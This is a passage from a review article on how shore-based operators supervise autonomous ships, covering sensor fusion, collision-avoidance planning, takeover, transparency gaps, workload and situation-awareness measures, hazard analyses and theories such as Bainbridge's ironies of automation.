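# Transparency gaps in the remote operation of autonomous ships and their effects on operators

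## How autonomous ships are supervised from shore

An autonomous ship is a vessel that can run to some degree without human control. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, calls it a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. Some are cargo vessels, such as the Norwegian electric container ship *Yara Birkeland*, and others are small ferries or research boats. Even highly automated ships usually have a person in charge. That person may follow the ship on screens from a remote operation centre (ROC), a control room that is usually ashore.

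An officer on a ship's bridge can look out of the window and feel the hull slow down, but an operator ashore has only what the sensors pick up and the data link delivers. If software is steering, the operator also depends on the display to show what the software is about to do. Human factors researchers study whether missing information leads operators to lose track of the situation, rely on the software too much or too little, or have more to do than they can manage.

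### From the sensors to the screen

Suppose a small container ship is running north along a coast at 12 knots with nobody on its bridge. Another ship comes into range 4.6 nautical miles away, about 40 degrees off the starboard (right-hand) bow, heading west at the same speed. Radar measures its distance and bearing. The other ship also broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system that large ships must carry but many small boats lack. Cameras provide images of the ship, and at short range laser scanners (lidar) detect its outline. Satellite positioning and motion sensors measure the container ship's own position and movement.

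Software then combines these readings in a step called sensor fusion. It matches the radar echo, the AIS report and the shape in the camera image, treats them as one object, and keeps a running estimate of where that object is and where it is going. This estimate, called a track, usually appears as a small symbol on the operator's chart. A symbol based on three agreeing sensors can look exactly like one based on a single weak echo. To tell them apart, the operator has to look elsewhere on the display, which may not show the difference at all.

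*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), a survey of 100 studies, calls this sensing stage navigation. In the next stage, guidance, software plans the route and works out avoiding manoeuvres. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) outlines one common method. The planner takes a limited set of options, such as holding course, slowing down or turning by various amounts, and simulates each against the predicted tracks. It then gives each option a score that combines the risk of collision, a penalty for breaking the COLREGs (the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea) and the effort of the manoeuvre. The planner chooses the option with the lowest score and repeats the calculation as new data arrive. Here the other vessel is crossing from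 starboard, so the COLREGs oblige the container ship to give way, and turning to starboard to pass behind the other ship gets a much lower score than cutting across its bow.

Planners of this kind work with geometry and rules. Christensen and colleagues point out that these planners do not interpret a flag that means divers are in the water, or a fire on a nearby vessel. Such situations are rare and hard to list in advance, and they are a large part of why a person is kept in the system.

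The last stage on board is control, which turns the chosen path into commands. Christensen's team, mostly based at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), works with *milliAmpere1*, a five-metre electric research vessel. Its controller continually adjusts four steerable thrusters to head for a point ten metres ahead on the path. On the container ship, similar software would move the rudder and set the engine. The sensors then register the new position, and the cycle repeats.

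Everything the operator learns has to cross the data link. *milliAmpere1* uses a 5G mobile connection, while a ship far from the coast would need satellites. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) depicts the ship and centre as a single flow of information. Communication software carries the ship's data and its model of the surroundings to the centre, and takes commands back. The interface turns the data into images, sounds and sometimes touch, and also handles calls with the port and other ships. The operator uses all this to build a mental model of what is going on and bases decisions on it. One hazard the paper lists is a display that doesn't adequately warn the operator when its data are out of date. At 12 knots a ship covers about 370 metres a minute, so a position that is half a minute old is wrong by the length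 of a large ship.

The screens vary considerably from one centre to another. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes how NTNU developed its Prometheus workstation through seven rounds of design. In it, Ole Andreas Alsos of the university's Shore Control Lab says that remote operation is about "creating presence" as well as sending information. How far a screen can create presence is an open question, and it is central to much of the research on remote operation.

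### Supervision, control and takeover

In remote supervision the operator watches while the software steers, whereas in remote control the operator steers from a distance. The international vocabulary for autonomous ships, ISO/TS 23860, makes finer distinctions, as Neurohr and colleagues set out. *Monitoring* is watching the ship and its surroundings for anything abnormal. In *tactical control* the operator influences the software's decisions, for example by changing the route or speed, while the software goes on steering. In *direct control* the operator overrides the software and works the ship's functions by hand. In *strategic control* the operator gives instructions to a whole fleet, such as a policy for saving fuel. Only direct control is remote control in the sense used here, though tactical control is a borderline case because the operator makes the decision and the software carries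 it out.

A single port call can involve several forms of supervision. In an example from Neurohr and colleagues, a ship approaches a harbour under automatic control, and the shape of the harbour makes berthing difficult. The operator may help by adjusting what the software does, or may take direct control of individual functions.

A takeover is the change from remote supervision to remote control. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) explain that it can begin when the automation detects a critical event and hands over control, or when the operator detects the event and takes control unprompted. They use the word "takeover" only for the unprompted kind, but here it covers both. Operators rely more on the display in an unprompted takeover, because no alarm tells them where to look. Zhang and colleagues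 describe a worse possibility, in which neither the software nor the operator notices the hazard.

A supervisor who has watched a screen for hours while nothing happened may not be ready to act. The systematic review *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022) describes how a bored supervisor can fall "out of the loop", losing track of the process and needing time to catch up before acting. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment on highly automated inland vessels that points to takeover times of more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. For ocean-going merchant ships, *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, reports expert estimates that run to minutes, including the walk to the controls. These estimates vary widely and are judgements rather than measured times. Even the longer ones would leave enough time in the open-water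 encounter described above, but they might not in a harbour.

Designers therefore try to buy time. When the monitoring software on *milliAmpere1* meets a scene unlike those in its stored examples, it raises an alert. A vision-language model, a type of AI that takes in an image and answers in text, then picks one cautious path from up to 15 candidates, or holds the vessel still. The vessel moves at one knot until the operator takes the joystick or the alert clears. The takeover itself is gradual:

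$$\tau = (1-\alpha)\,\tau_{m} + (0.5 + 0.5\,\alpha)\,\tau_{h}$$

Here $\tau$ is the force the thrusters should deliver, $\tau_m$ is the software's command, $\tau_h$ is the operator's joystick input, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 over a set period. When the operator first touches the joystick, the operator's input counts at half strength and the software's at full strength. By the end of the period, only the operator's input counts. Until then, both are steering, so there is no simple answer to who has control.

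The IMO's own classification is coarser. It drew up four degrees of autonomy for a review of its treaties, and IMO's *Autonomous shipping* still lists them:

| Degree | Seafarers on board | How the ship runs |
|---|---|---|
| One | Yes, operating the ship and ready to take control | Some processes are automatic, at times without supervision |
| Two | Yes, available to take control | People control and operate it from another location |
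| Three | No | People control and operate it from another location |
| Four | Not specified | The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself |

The degrees of autonomy reveal little about the operator's job. Degrees two and three do not distinguish steering a ship from watching software steer it. The degrees are also not a hierarchy, and *Autonomous ships*, by the international shipping association BIMCO, notes that a ship can operate at more than one degree during a voyage. *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy* (Shahbakhsh, 2026) argues for dropping the labels entirely, since IMO's 2026 *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* uses functions and modes of operation instead. Much of the research still uses the labels.

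### Transparency and explanation

Transparency is the extent to which a system lets its operator see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. A transparency gap is information that an operator needs for a decision but does not get in usable form. For example, the operator might not know about a fishing boat that the radar missed, a cooling pump that is losing pressure, or the reason for a turn.

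A system can disclose everything without helping its operator understand it. If the container ship's planner displayed its score for every option at every update, it would hide nothing, but nobody could read it all in time. An explanation is a selection from that material for a particular person, such as "giving way to the ship on the starboard bow, turning 30 degrees right". It is easier to use, but it can be clear and still omit the one fact that mattered. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that even a fully transparent AI is not necessarily explainable, because a person still has to notice the explanation and accept it. Elsewhere in the same review, they treat "explainable AI" and "automation transparency" as two names for the same thing. This is common in the field, so it is worth checking what operators in an experiment on "transparency" actually saw on the screen.

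In a small trial on *milliAmpere1*, Christensen and colleagues asked five people to imagine that they were in charge of several ferries and to take over one that had met an anomaly, a diver's flag on a buoy. The display described the software's account of the scene in words, and a map showed the predicted path. All five took over safely and docked the vessel, but several did not know whether the software was acting or only making a suggestion. Participants found the text too long to use at the moment of action, and they often overlooked the markers showing the time since detection. Three of the five had never driven a boat and there was only one scenario, so the trial cannot show how common such confusion would be among trained operators, but it does show that confusion can occur even when the information is on the screen. The researchers attributed the overlooked markers to placement and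 salience and did not count them as an information gap. They were a gap by the definition above, because the information was not in a form that people under time pressure could use.

### One encounter, several concepts

Situation awareness (SA) has three levels in the standard account, which comes from the American engineer Mica Endsley. Level 1 is perceiving what is there. In the encounter, the operator notices a ship on the starboard bow, heading west at 12 knots. Level 2 is understanding what it means: the two ships are on crossing courses, and the container ship must give way. Level 3 is projecting what will happen next, and navigators have two numbers for that. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance that will separate the ships if both hold course and speed. The time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long they have until then. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the position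 of the other ship relative to one's own and $\mathbf{v}$ is its relative velocity,

$$\text{TCPA} = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad \text{CPA} = |\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{v}\,\text{TCPA}|$$

If the other ship is 3 miles east and 3.5 miles north of the container ship, the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is about 16 minutes. The distance between the ships at that point (CPA) is about 0.35 nautical miles, or 650 metres, which is uncomfortably close in open water. If the container ship immediately turns 30 degrees to starboard, the CPA grows to about 1.5 miles.

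The closest point of approach (CPA) is simple to calculate, but the inputs are estimates. If the other ship's tracked course is wrong by five degrees, the true CPA could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.55 miles. According to Zhang and colleagues, some displays colour the risk in five steps from no hazard to extreme danger. A colour is quick to read, but unless the designer adds something more, the operator can't tell how reliable the underlying number is.

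Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Watching this one encounter for 16 minutes is light work. It becomes heavier if the port calls on the radio and an engine alarm sounds at the same time, even though the movement of the two ships has not changed. Low workload does not guarantee good awareness, because an operator who has stopped paying attention also has a low workload.

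Trust calibration is the match between how much an operator relies on a system and how reliable it is. If the planner proposes a starboard turn, accepting it is sensible when the tracks are right but a mistake when the sensors have missed a small boat in the path of the turn. An operator who always accepts will make that mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe how researchers score such choices with signal detection theory, a method for separating correct detections from errors. When the task is to detect bad plans, stopping a bad plan is a hit, letting one through is a miss, overriding a good plan is a false alarm, and accepting a good plan is a correct rejection. Measuring calibration takes a series of decisions in which the software is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the researcher must know when it was right.

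Zhang and colleagues found that studies usually measure trust with questionnaires on which people rate their agreement with a set of statements. The answers record how much people feel they trust the system, but not whether that trust is deserved. A display that raises the ratings for an unreliable planner is harmful because it increases misplaced trust.

### How researchers measure awareness and workload

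The best-known test of SA is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in the late 1980s. The researcher freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions at all three levels, such as where the nearest ship is, which vessel must give way and how close they will pass. The researcher checks the answers against the simulator's data, so the score does not depend on how aware people believe they are. The main weakness of SAGAT is that it relies on memory. An operator who knows where to find the CPA, and therefore doesn't memorise it, does badly once the screen goes blank. The freezes also interrupt the task, and the questions can teach people what to watch for in the next run. SAGAT cannot be used on a real ship under way, because the situation cannot be paused.

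Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, participants rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also make 15 pairwise comparisons to show which scales mattered most, and the researcher weights the average accordingly. Many studies skip that step. The questionnaire is cheap and quick, but it relies on recollection. Half an hour of boredom and 40 seconds of panic receive one middling score, even though researchers studying remote supervision may care most about those 40 seconds.

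Physiological signals can be used to track workload from moment to moment without asking the operator questions. Zhang and colleagues mention electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to track blood oxygen in the outer layers of the brain. Other researchers record heart rate or pupil size. These signals are hard to interpret because pupils also widen when the room gets darker, and the heart beats faster from alarm as well as from hard thinking. None of these signals can show whether the operator has understood the situation.

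The measures fail in different ways, so a finding is stronger when two of them agree, or when one agrees with what people did, such as how soon they took over and how close the ships came.

### Hidden reasoning, distance and the number of ships

If a container ship's turn surprises its operator, there are at least three possible reasons, and much of the literature does not distinguish between them.

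An operator ashore may fail to anticipate or understand an autonomous ship's turn for several reasons. The planner may not have shown why it was turning, or that it was about to. This hidden reasoning would be just as much of a problem for an officer on the ship's own bridge. The operator also lacks ship sense, the feel for a vessel that comes from its motion, sound and vibration and from the view outside. This would be true even if the ship had no planner and the operator steered it by joystick. Finally, the operator may have been looking at another ship, in which case good cameras and a clear explanation help little.

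Remote operators can have poor awareness of a ship's situation for different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. Explanations help when the system's reasoning is hidden, better sensors and communication links help when the problem is distance, and fewer ships or better alarms help when the operator is overstretched. A study that finds poor awareness without identifying the cause is little help in choosing a remedy.

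The causes also worsen one another. *What factors may influence decision-making* cites the concern that operators who are not on board need more data about the ship, and that the extra data can overload them. Each additional ship increases the workload further. Zhang and colleagues describe one proposal in which a single operator looks after up to six ships in quiet open water and gives each about ten minutes an hour. At that rate, the 16-minute encounter could begin and end while the operator was busy with the other five. Christensen and colleagues report that today's centres mostly assign one operator to one vessel. They knew of no published demonstration that one person can supervise several vessels with acceptable performance in realistic conditions.

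Few studies vary more than one of these causes. An experiment by Veitch and colleagues is a partial exception. Its 32 participants supervised either one vessel or three, with or without a decision support system (software that recommends an action but leaves the choice to the operator). The researchers also varied the time available, the length of the watch beforehand and whether participants were navigators or video gamers. However, providing recommendations does not test the effect of showing operators the reasoning behind them, and no group worked from a ship's bridge for comparison.

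## Where information is lost: task and hazard analyses

Researchers have studied remote operation mainly through theoretical analysis, because they had few accidents or operating records to work from. Task analysts break the operator's job into decisions and list the information each decision requires. Hazard analysts start from an accident and work backwards to the commands and missing information that could lead to it. Both need to know what happens to information about the ship and its surroundings before it reaches the operator's screen.

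### What drops out on the way to the screen

Some information never reaches a sensor. On the bridge of the container ship, an officer would feel the bow slam into a wave, hear the engine change its note and notice a fishing boat coming out from behind a headland without looking at an instrument. An operator ashore loses this ship sense. *On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in a Shore Control Center* (Ramos, Utne and Mosleh, 2018) lists slamming, rolling, heaving and pitching among the movements that a remote operation centre would have to convey. A motion sensor can measure the roll, but the operator ashore has to look at a number on a display to know that it has changed. Cameras restore part of the view, although a simulator test suggests that a narrow camera view can change how an operator manoeuvres.

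Engine room sensors are usually designed for ships where an engineer can walk over and look. *Future Directions for Human-Centered Transparent Systems for Engine Room Monitoring* (2021) gives the example of bilge alarms, which detect liquid in the bottom of the ship. Shipbuilders fit them only where leaks are likely, and an alarm does not identify the liquid or its source. An engineer on board can find out, but an operator ashore has to plan a response without knowing whether the ship is leaking fuel or taking on seawater. Similarly, exhaust temperature can show that a diesel engine is running badly, but not which part the crew should replace at the next port.

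Sensor readings can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues name drift, noise and poor calibration as reasons why neither the software nor the operator may have reliable data. Suppose the container ship's heading sensor has drifted by one degree. Radar measures bearings relative to the bow, so an object 4.6 nautical miles away appears about 150 metres from its true position. All other radar contacts shift by the same angle, so the picture still looks orderly. Comparing a large ship's radar position with the one it broadcasts over AIS could reveal the fault, but this check isn't possible for a small boat without AIS. Even when sensor readings conflict, the operator may see only a single fused track.

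The reasons for a planner's choice can also be lost. If a planner scores each option, engineers can retrieve the reasons as numbers, but a single turn may depend on several ships, the coastline and the weight the designers gave each penalty. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the causal logic behind avoidance manoeuvres as often complex and hard to convey to a navigator.

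Learned models pose a different problem. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, which a training program adjusts until the network performs well on examples. Its makers can inspect every setting and still find none that means "this is a buoy" or "give way". They can alter parts of an image to see which changes affect the answer, but this only lets them estimate the reason for it. Zhang and colleagues add that incomplete or skewed training data can bias the network's decisions, and that operators and the crews of nearby ships may struggle to predict those decisions. A better display alone cannot solve this problem because the network provides no readable reason to show.

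Many ships will combine the two kinds of software, using a neural network to detect objects and a rule-based planner to steer around them. The planner might correctly report that it is turning to give way to a ship on the starboard bow when the network has missed a kayak in the path of the turn. The explanation would be accurate, but it would not tell the operator that the turn is dangerous.

More information is lost on the data link. A two-second delay at 12 knots corresponds to about 12 metres of travel. This hardly matters to an operator supervising an encounter 16 minutes away, but one berthing the ship by joystick sees the effect of each correction late and may overcorrect. When the connection is poor, software compresses the video and discards fine detail, and a small boat a mile away may be only a few pixels wide. A frozen picture of a calm sea looks much like a live one. According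 to Zhang and colleagues, delay and poor image quality can lead operators to make different decisions in identical encounters.

Finally, a designer chooses what to put on the screen. Ramos and colleagues describe the trade-off as an inverted U, in which more information improves performance up to a point, after which performance falls quickly. Substitutes for the view and feel of the ship add to everything the bridge instruments show, so they can push an operator ashore past that point.

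### What a supervisor needs to know

To judge which of these losses matter, researchers need to know what information a supervisor uses. Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at the classification society DNV, which sets technical standards for ships, used a goal-directed task analysis to work this out for collision avoidance. The analyst starts with a goal, identifies the decisions that serve it and asks what information each decision requires. In the crossing encounter, the goal is to pass the other ship safely. To decide whether to give way, the navigator needs to know the other ship's bearing, course and type, and any restriction on its ability to manoeuvre. The navigator must also decide how far to turn, which depends on the room available to starboard.

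Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, combines the COLREGs with interviews and on-site observations of 11 navigators. *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (van de Merwe, 2023) describes the analysis, which first covered how navigators avoid collisions themselves and then how their job changes when software does it and they monitor. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues) concludes that supervisors need information about the traffic and also insight into how the software processes that information. These requirements fall into four groups, which the table below matches with the losses already described.

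| Group | What the supervisor needs to know | How it can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | What the software has detected, what it has classified each object as, and whether the sensors are working | A sensor misses a boat or drifts, or fusion hides a disagreement |
| Risk picture | Which ships the software treats as a threat, what kind of encounter it has identified, and where there is room to manoeuvre | The scores stay inside the planner, or a learned model offers no readable reason |
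| Planned actions | Whether the ship will give way or hold its course, and its next turns and speeds | The display shows only the present course |
| Action execution | Whether the ship is carrying out the plan | The data arrive late or not at all |

The analysis does not determine how much of this information to show, or when. Van de Merwe and colleagues expect that showing everything at once would overload the supervisor. They suggest starting with the software's decision, since a supervisor probably wants to know first whether the ship will avoid the collision. They built experimental displays that follow this order.

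The requirements also come from people who steer ships from the bridge, because hardly anyone had experience of supervising a ship from shore. The requirements mainly address hidden reasoning, so an operator could have everything in the table and still not know that the ship had begun to roll heavily or that there was smoke in the engine room.

### A takeover command, step by step

Hazard analysts ask what happens when an operator lacks some of this information. Many who study autonomous ships use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In STPA, an accident is a failure of control, which can happen even if no component breaks. For example, a ship could hit a boat that no sensor had detected, even if the planner avoided every object in its data and the operator responded correctly to everything on the display.

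The analyst first defines the accidents to prevent, the hazardous states that could lead to them and the constraints that would keep the ship out of those states. The analyst then diagrams the control structure, with commands going one way and feedback the other. *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships* identified 10 control actions and 14 feedback mechanisms for a remotely controlled ship with a small crew on board. Next, the analyst asks how each command could become unsafe, and why someone might give it or fail to give it. The answers depend on context. For example, the paper points out that an unintended turn is a hazard only if another vessel or an obstacle is nearby.

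During remote supervision, the main command to analyse is the takeover itself. In the crossing encounter, the accident to prevent is a collision, and the constraint is that the container ship must keep a safe distance from every other vessel. The software plans to turn 30 degrees to starboard. STPA's standard questions then produce cases like these:

| Takeover command | What happens in the encounter | Missing information that could explain it |
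|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The operator lets the software turn towards a small boat | No sensor has detected the boat, so the chart shows clear water |
| Given needlessly | The planned turn is safe, but the operator takes over and holds course, so the two ships pass about 650 metres apart | The display does not show that the software is about to give way |
| Given too early | The operator takes over at the first alarm and turns before checking the traffic on that side | The alarm comes without a picture of the surroundings |
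| Given too late | The operator sees the small boat only when there is no room left to turn away | The video is delayed, and nothing on the screen shows its age |

The analyst turns each case into a requirement. The needless takeover suggests that the display should show a planned turn early enough for the operator to check it. The missed takeover calls for better sensors, and the late takeover calls for a faster link or a visible time stamp.

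Analysts also ask whether someone stops a command too soon or continues it too long. An operator who has taken over, for example, could hand the ship back to the software before the encounter is over. An operator may also be wrong about who is steering. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, attribute this kind of error to an inaccurate mental model of the system and use STPA to look for its sources.

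STPA is less good at explaining why people act as they do, so some researchers add a method from the study of human error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into four levels, from the unsafe act to the organisation behind it. In their example, an operator sends a collision-avoidance command too late after losing track of the situation because of too much information and a cluttered interface. Inadequate simulator training and a failure to monitor the operator's workload contribute to this, and both stem from a company policy that puts throughput ahead of the centre's design and the management of fatigue. The chain is plausible, but the case is hypothetical. In the wider case study, a panel of five experts helped identify hazards, unsafe commands and causes.

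### From tasks to error probabilities

In *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships* (2019), Ramos, Utne and Mosleh used hierarchical task analysis, which divides a job into goals and subgoals. They then sorted the tasks using IDAC, a model of how operators in a crew take in information, make decisions and act on them. For each task, they asked how the operator could fail.

Zhang and colleagues summarise five ways a hazard can unfold. In the simplest, the software detects the hazard and proposes a manoeuvre, the operator accepts it, and the software carries it out. The operator may instead reject the proposal and steer by hand, or may have to steer because the software has detected the hazard but found no solution. In the other two scenarios, either only the operator detects the hazard or neither the operator nor the software does.

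The operator needs different information in each scenario. To judge a proposal, the operator needs to know what it is based on. When only the operator can spot the hazard, the planner's reasons are of little use, and detection depends on the cameras, the radar picture and whether the operator is looking at the right ship. Zhang and colleagues trace missed hazards to errors in taking in information, and the acceptance of a bad plan to errors in decision-making. Steering by hand adds execution errors, such as a wrong rudder angle, and communication breakdowns among the crew.

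In 2023, Cheng and colleagues combined IDAC with STPA in a method called STPA-Cog. Analysts using it generate control scenarios, which are situations in which a command could go wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that Cheng's team found about 51% more of these scenarios during decision-making in remote control than in remote supervision. They take this as evidence that remote control is more mentally demanding for operators.

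That may be true, but the count is weak evidence for it. A supervisor's only command in the analysis is the switch to remote control, whereas an operator who is steering also chooses rudder angles and engine settings. Analysts will tend to find more scenarios when they have more commands to examine. The total also depends on how finely they divide the scenarios, since "the operator misreads the radar" could be one scenario or four. And the count does not show that supervision is safer, because a single scenario, such as failing to take over, could account for most of the accidents.

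Human reliability analysis goes a step further and estimates how likely each error is. In several methods, the analyst starts with a baseline probability and multiplies it by factors for the conditions of work:

$$P = P_0 \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n$$

Here $P$ is the probability of error, $P_0$ is the baseline, and each $m$ represents a condition such as training, stress or display quality. Suppose an operator fails to notice a hazard one time in 100 under normal conditions. If a poor display multiplies the risk by ten and high stress doubles it, the probability rises to 20%.

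The result depends on the quality of the factors. Ramos and colleagues warn that the factors in many methods overlap, so an analyst can count the same problem twice. A flood of simultaneous alarms, for example, could count as both a bad display and a source of stress. Without the double counting, the probability in the example would be 10%. They also note that most of these methods come from nuclear power plants, where the factors that affect operators may differ from those in a remote operation centre.

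Later work has tried to adapt the methods to ships. *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2020) introduces a method for analysing the operator's and the software's tasks together, because responsibility can shift between them during a voyage. *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance* starts from the tasks of a traditional crew, uses hypothetical faults and expert opinion to identify errors that remote operators might make, and puts them into a quantitative risk model. Designers can use such a model to rank errors, but the ranking depends on what the experts expected to go wrong.

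### A floating log and twelve participants

A less formal method is to walk a group of people through one event. In *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel*, Hoem, Veitch and Vasstein (2022) did this for *milliAmpere2*, an autonomous passenger ferry for an urban canal. They adapted CRIOP, a method the oil and gas industry has used since about 1990 to check its control rooms. In the scenario, a partly submerged log lies in the ferry's path. The ferry stops, holds its position and notifies the operator ashore, who can take over with a switch and steer by joystick.

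Twelve people, including mariners, engineers and designers, met online for two hours. A diagram showed the events in order, with screenshots from a simulator. At each step the group asked what could go wrong, what the operator would want to do and what would happen if the operator lacked or misunderstood a piece of information.

Several of the problems they found were transparency gaps. Messages appeared in the lower left corner of the screen, where an operator could miss them, so the group wanted them in the centre. The picture did not show which object the ferry had detected, so an operator who saw a log and a buoy could not tell which had made the ferry stop. Participants suggested drawing a box around the detected object and showing the zone in which the ferry expected a collision. They also asked how the operator would learn the condition of the technical systems.

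Other problems concerned the operator's role and procedures more than the display. The design team had described the shore operator's tasks in a background document for the workshop, but the ferry's concept of operations, which sets out how the ferry should run, did not cover that role. The group wanted a list of the situations that required intervention, and asked what skills and training the job needed. There was no overall plan for alarms, and the group thought that on-screen notifications alone were insufficient. It was also unclear what would happen after the ferry had dropped anchor with passengers on board, so an operator could have excellent situation awareness at that point and still not know what to do.

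The project had originally planned for a safety operator on the ferry, and the researchers moved that role ashore for the workshop, which helps to explain why so much was missing. Hoem and colleagues compare their results with an earlier STPA study of two urban passenger ferries. That study left the shore control centre out of the system under analysis, so it was unlikely to find the operator's errors. The hazards it identified concerned technical failures, the weather and water, and the passengers.

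The workshop was more limited than a typical CRIOP study, which takes several days and covers several scenarios. Four of the participants were on the design and engineering team, and none was a working remote operator of autonomous ships, because the job did not yet exist. Hoem and colleagues also caution that people with time to reflect may describe a different response from the one they would make in a real event.

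Neither the workshop nor STPA shows how often a failure would happen. A missed boat and a badly placed message each get one line in the results, though one might occur every week and the other once in ten years. Hoem and colleagues argue that autonomous ships have too little operating data for accurate risk estimates, and that any figures would be very uncertain. The lists are still useful for deciding what to fix in a design or test in a simulator, but they cannot establish that a given gap lowers operators' awareness, or by how much.

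### Does human error cause most collisions?

Papers on autonomous ships often confidently cite the share of accidents due to human error. Ramos and colleagues, citing a textbook by B. S. Dhillon, write that human error *contributes to* 89–96% of ship collisions. The review by Zhang and colleagues, published seven years later, makes a stronger claim with the same numbers, saying that human error is "the leading cause" of maritime accidents and *accounts for* 89–96% of collisions. If an officer misjudges a crossing in fog while the radar is faulty, human error contributed to the collision, but so did the fog and the radar. Shares of contributing factors can therefore add up to far more than 100%, and a high share for one does not make the others unimportant.

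Another common version is that human error causes 80% of all maritime accidents. By one account, this figure goes back to a British research board in 1976, long before ships carried AIS. Krzysztof Wróbel, one of the researchers behind the takeover-time estimates, traced its history in a 2021 paper, *Searching for the origins of the myth*. Wróbel found, among other problems, that authors confuse "human error" with "human factor" and "human element". The broader terms can also include tiredness, poor training or a badly designed bridge. Since people design, maintain and manage ships, a broad enough definition would cover almost every accident.

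Hoem and colleagues draw on a view of safety that treats human error as a symptom of deeper problems, such as poor design, rather than an explanation in itself. On this view, an investigator who finds that an operator took over too late should also ask what was on the screen. The percentage of accidents attributed to operators does not show whether such problems contributed.

Even an accurate percentage would not show that removing the crew makes ships safer, because accident records leave out most of the collisions that crews prevent. Suppose human error contributed to 90 of 100 collisions, and over the same period crews prevented 400 others that the equipment alone would not have avoided. Removing the crews could prevent at most 90 collisions and would allow 400 new ones. These numbers are invented, but nobody can rule out such a balance from accident reports alone. Remote operation also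 keeps people in the system, and Ramos and colleagues point out that operators ashore can still make errors.

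## Why missing information should impair a supervisor

Hazard analysts can identify missing information, but they need a theory of supervision to predict how its absence affects the operator. Psychologists and engineers developed the main theories before autonomous ships existed, for chemical plants, cockpits and military robots. The theories differ on whether supervisors perform badly because the display omits information or because watching is a poor way to stay informed, whatever the display shows. This difference matters for the design of a remote operation centre.

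### The ironies of automation

Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers also make mistakes, and they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. On the container ship, these are the unusual cases, such as a diver's flag. The operator's remaining job is to check that the software is working and to take over when it is not.

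Manual skills fade without practice, so a navigator who has spent two years watching software steer may handle the ship like a beginner. If the ship then responds strangely to a correction, the navigator cannot easily tell whether the steering has failed or the correction was wrong. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has already gone wrong and the navigator needs more skill than usual.

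A supervisor also needs knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge observed that people who control a plant by hand keep conclusions in their heads, such as what will need attention soon, rather than raw readings. These conclusions take time to build up, and some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Similarly, an officer who has watched the crossing traffic for half an hour may know that a fishing boat keeps changing course, which no single screen shows. An operator who has to take over in a hurry decides without that background.

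People also cannot simply watch more carefully. Bainbridge, citing studies of vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Monitoring therefore requires an alarm, and someone must still notice if the alarm fails.

The operator also cannot check the planner's decisions as it makes them if it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster. The operator can then only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and criteria, and work at a pace, that the person can follow, even if another method would be technically better. This goes further than most later work on transparency because it applies to the planner itself. Explanations on the screen would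 not meet this requirement if the underlying method were too fast or too complicated to follow.

### The automation conundrum

Endsley, whose three levels of situation awareness most of this research uses, described a related problem she called the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). The more automated and reliable a system becomes, the less its supervisors know about the situation and the less likely they are to take over successfully when needed.

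Under the conundrum, more reliable software can still make a fleet safer, but by less than the drop in failures suggests. Suppose that software fails on 10 of every 1,000 voyages and supervisors miss one failure in ten, which leaves one unhandled failure per 1,000 voyages. Engineers then cut the failures to one per 1,000 voyages, but supervisors have grown so unused to them that they miss half, which leaves one unhandled failure per 2,000 voyages. With these invented figures, a tenfold cut in software failures only halves the unhandled ones. A company that expected the full tenfold gain in safety and cut its staff accordingly would be understaffed.

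Researchers could test this idea by having some participants use software that often needs help and others use software that never does, then giving both groups the same failure. Those used to the reliable software should notice the failure later and understand less about it. These conditions are hard to reproduce in a simulator because a commercial ship's software might run for months between serious failures, while a simulator session lasts an hour or two. Participants who see three failures in an hour soon learn to expect more.

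In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, a 2018 experiment, people's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was. This counts against the idea that the conundrum arises because supervisors of reliable systems let their minds drift, though a supervisor who is not daydreaming can still look in the wrong place.

### How a supervisor falls out of the loop

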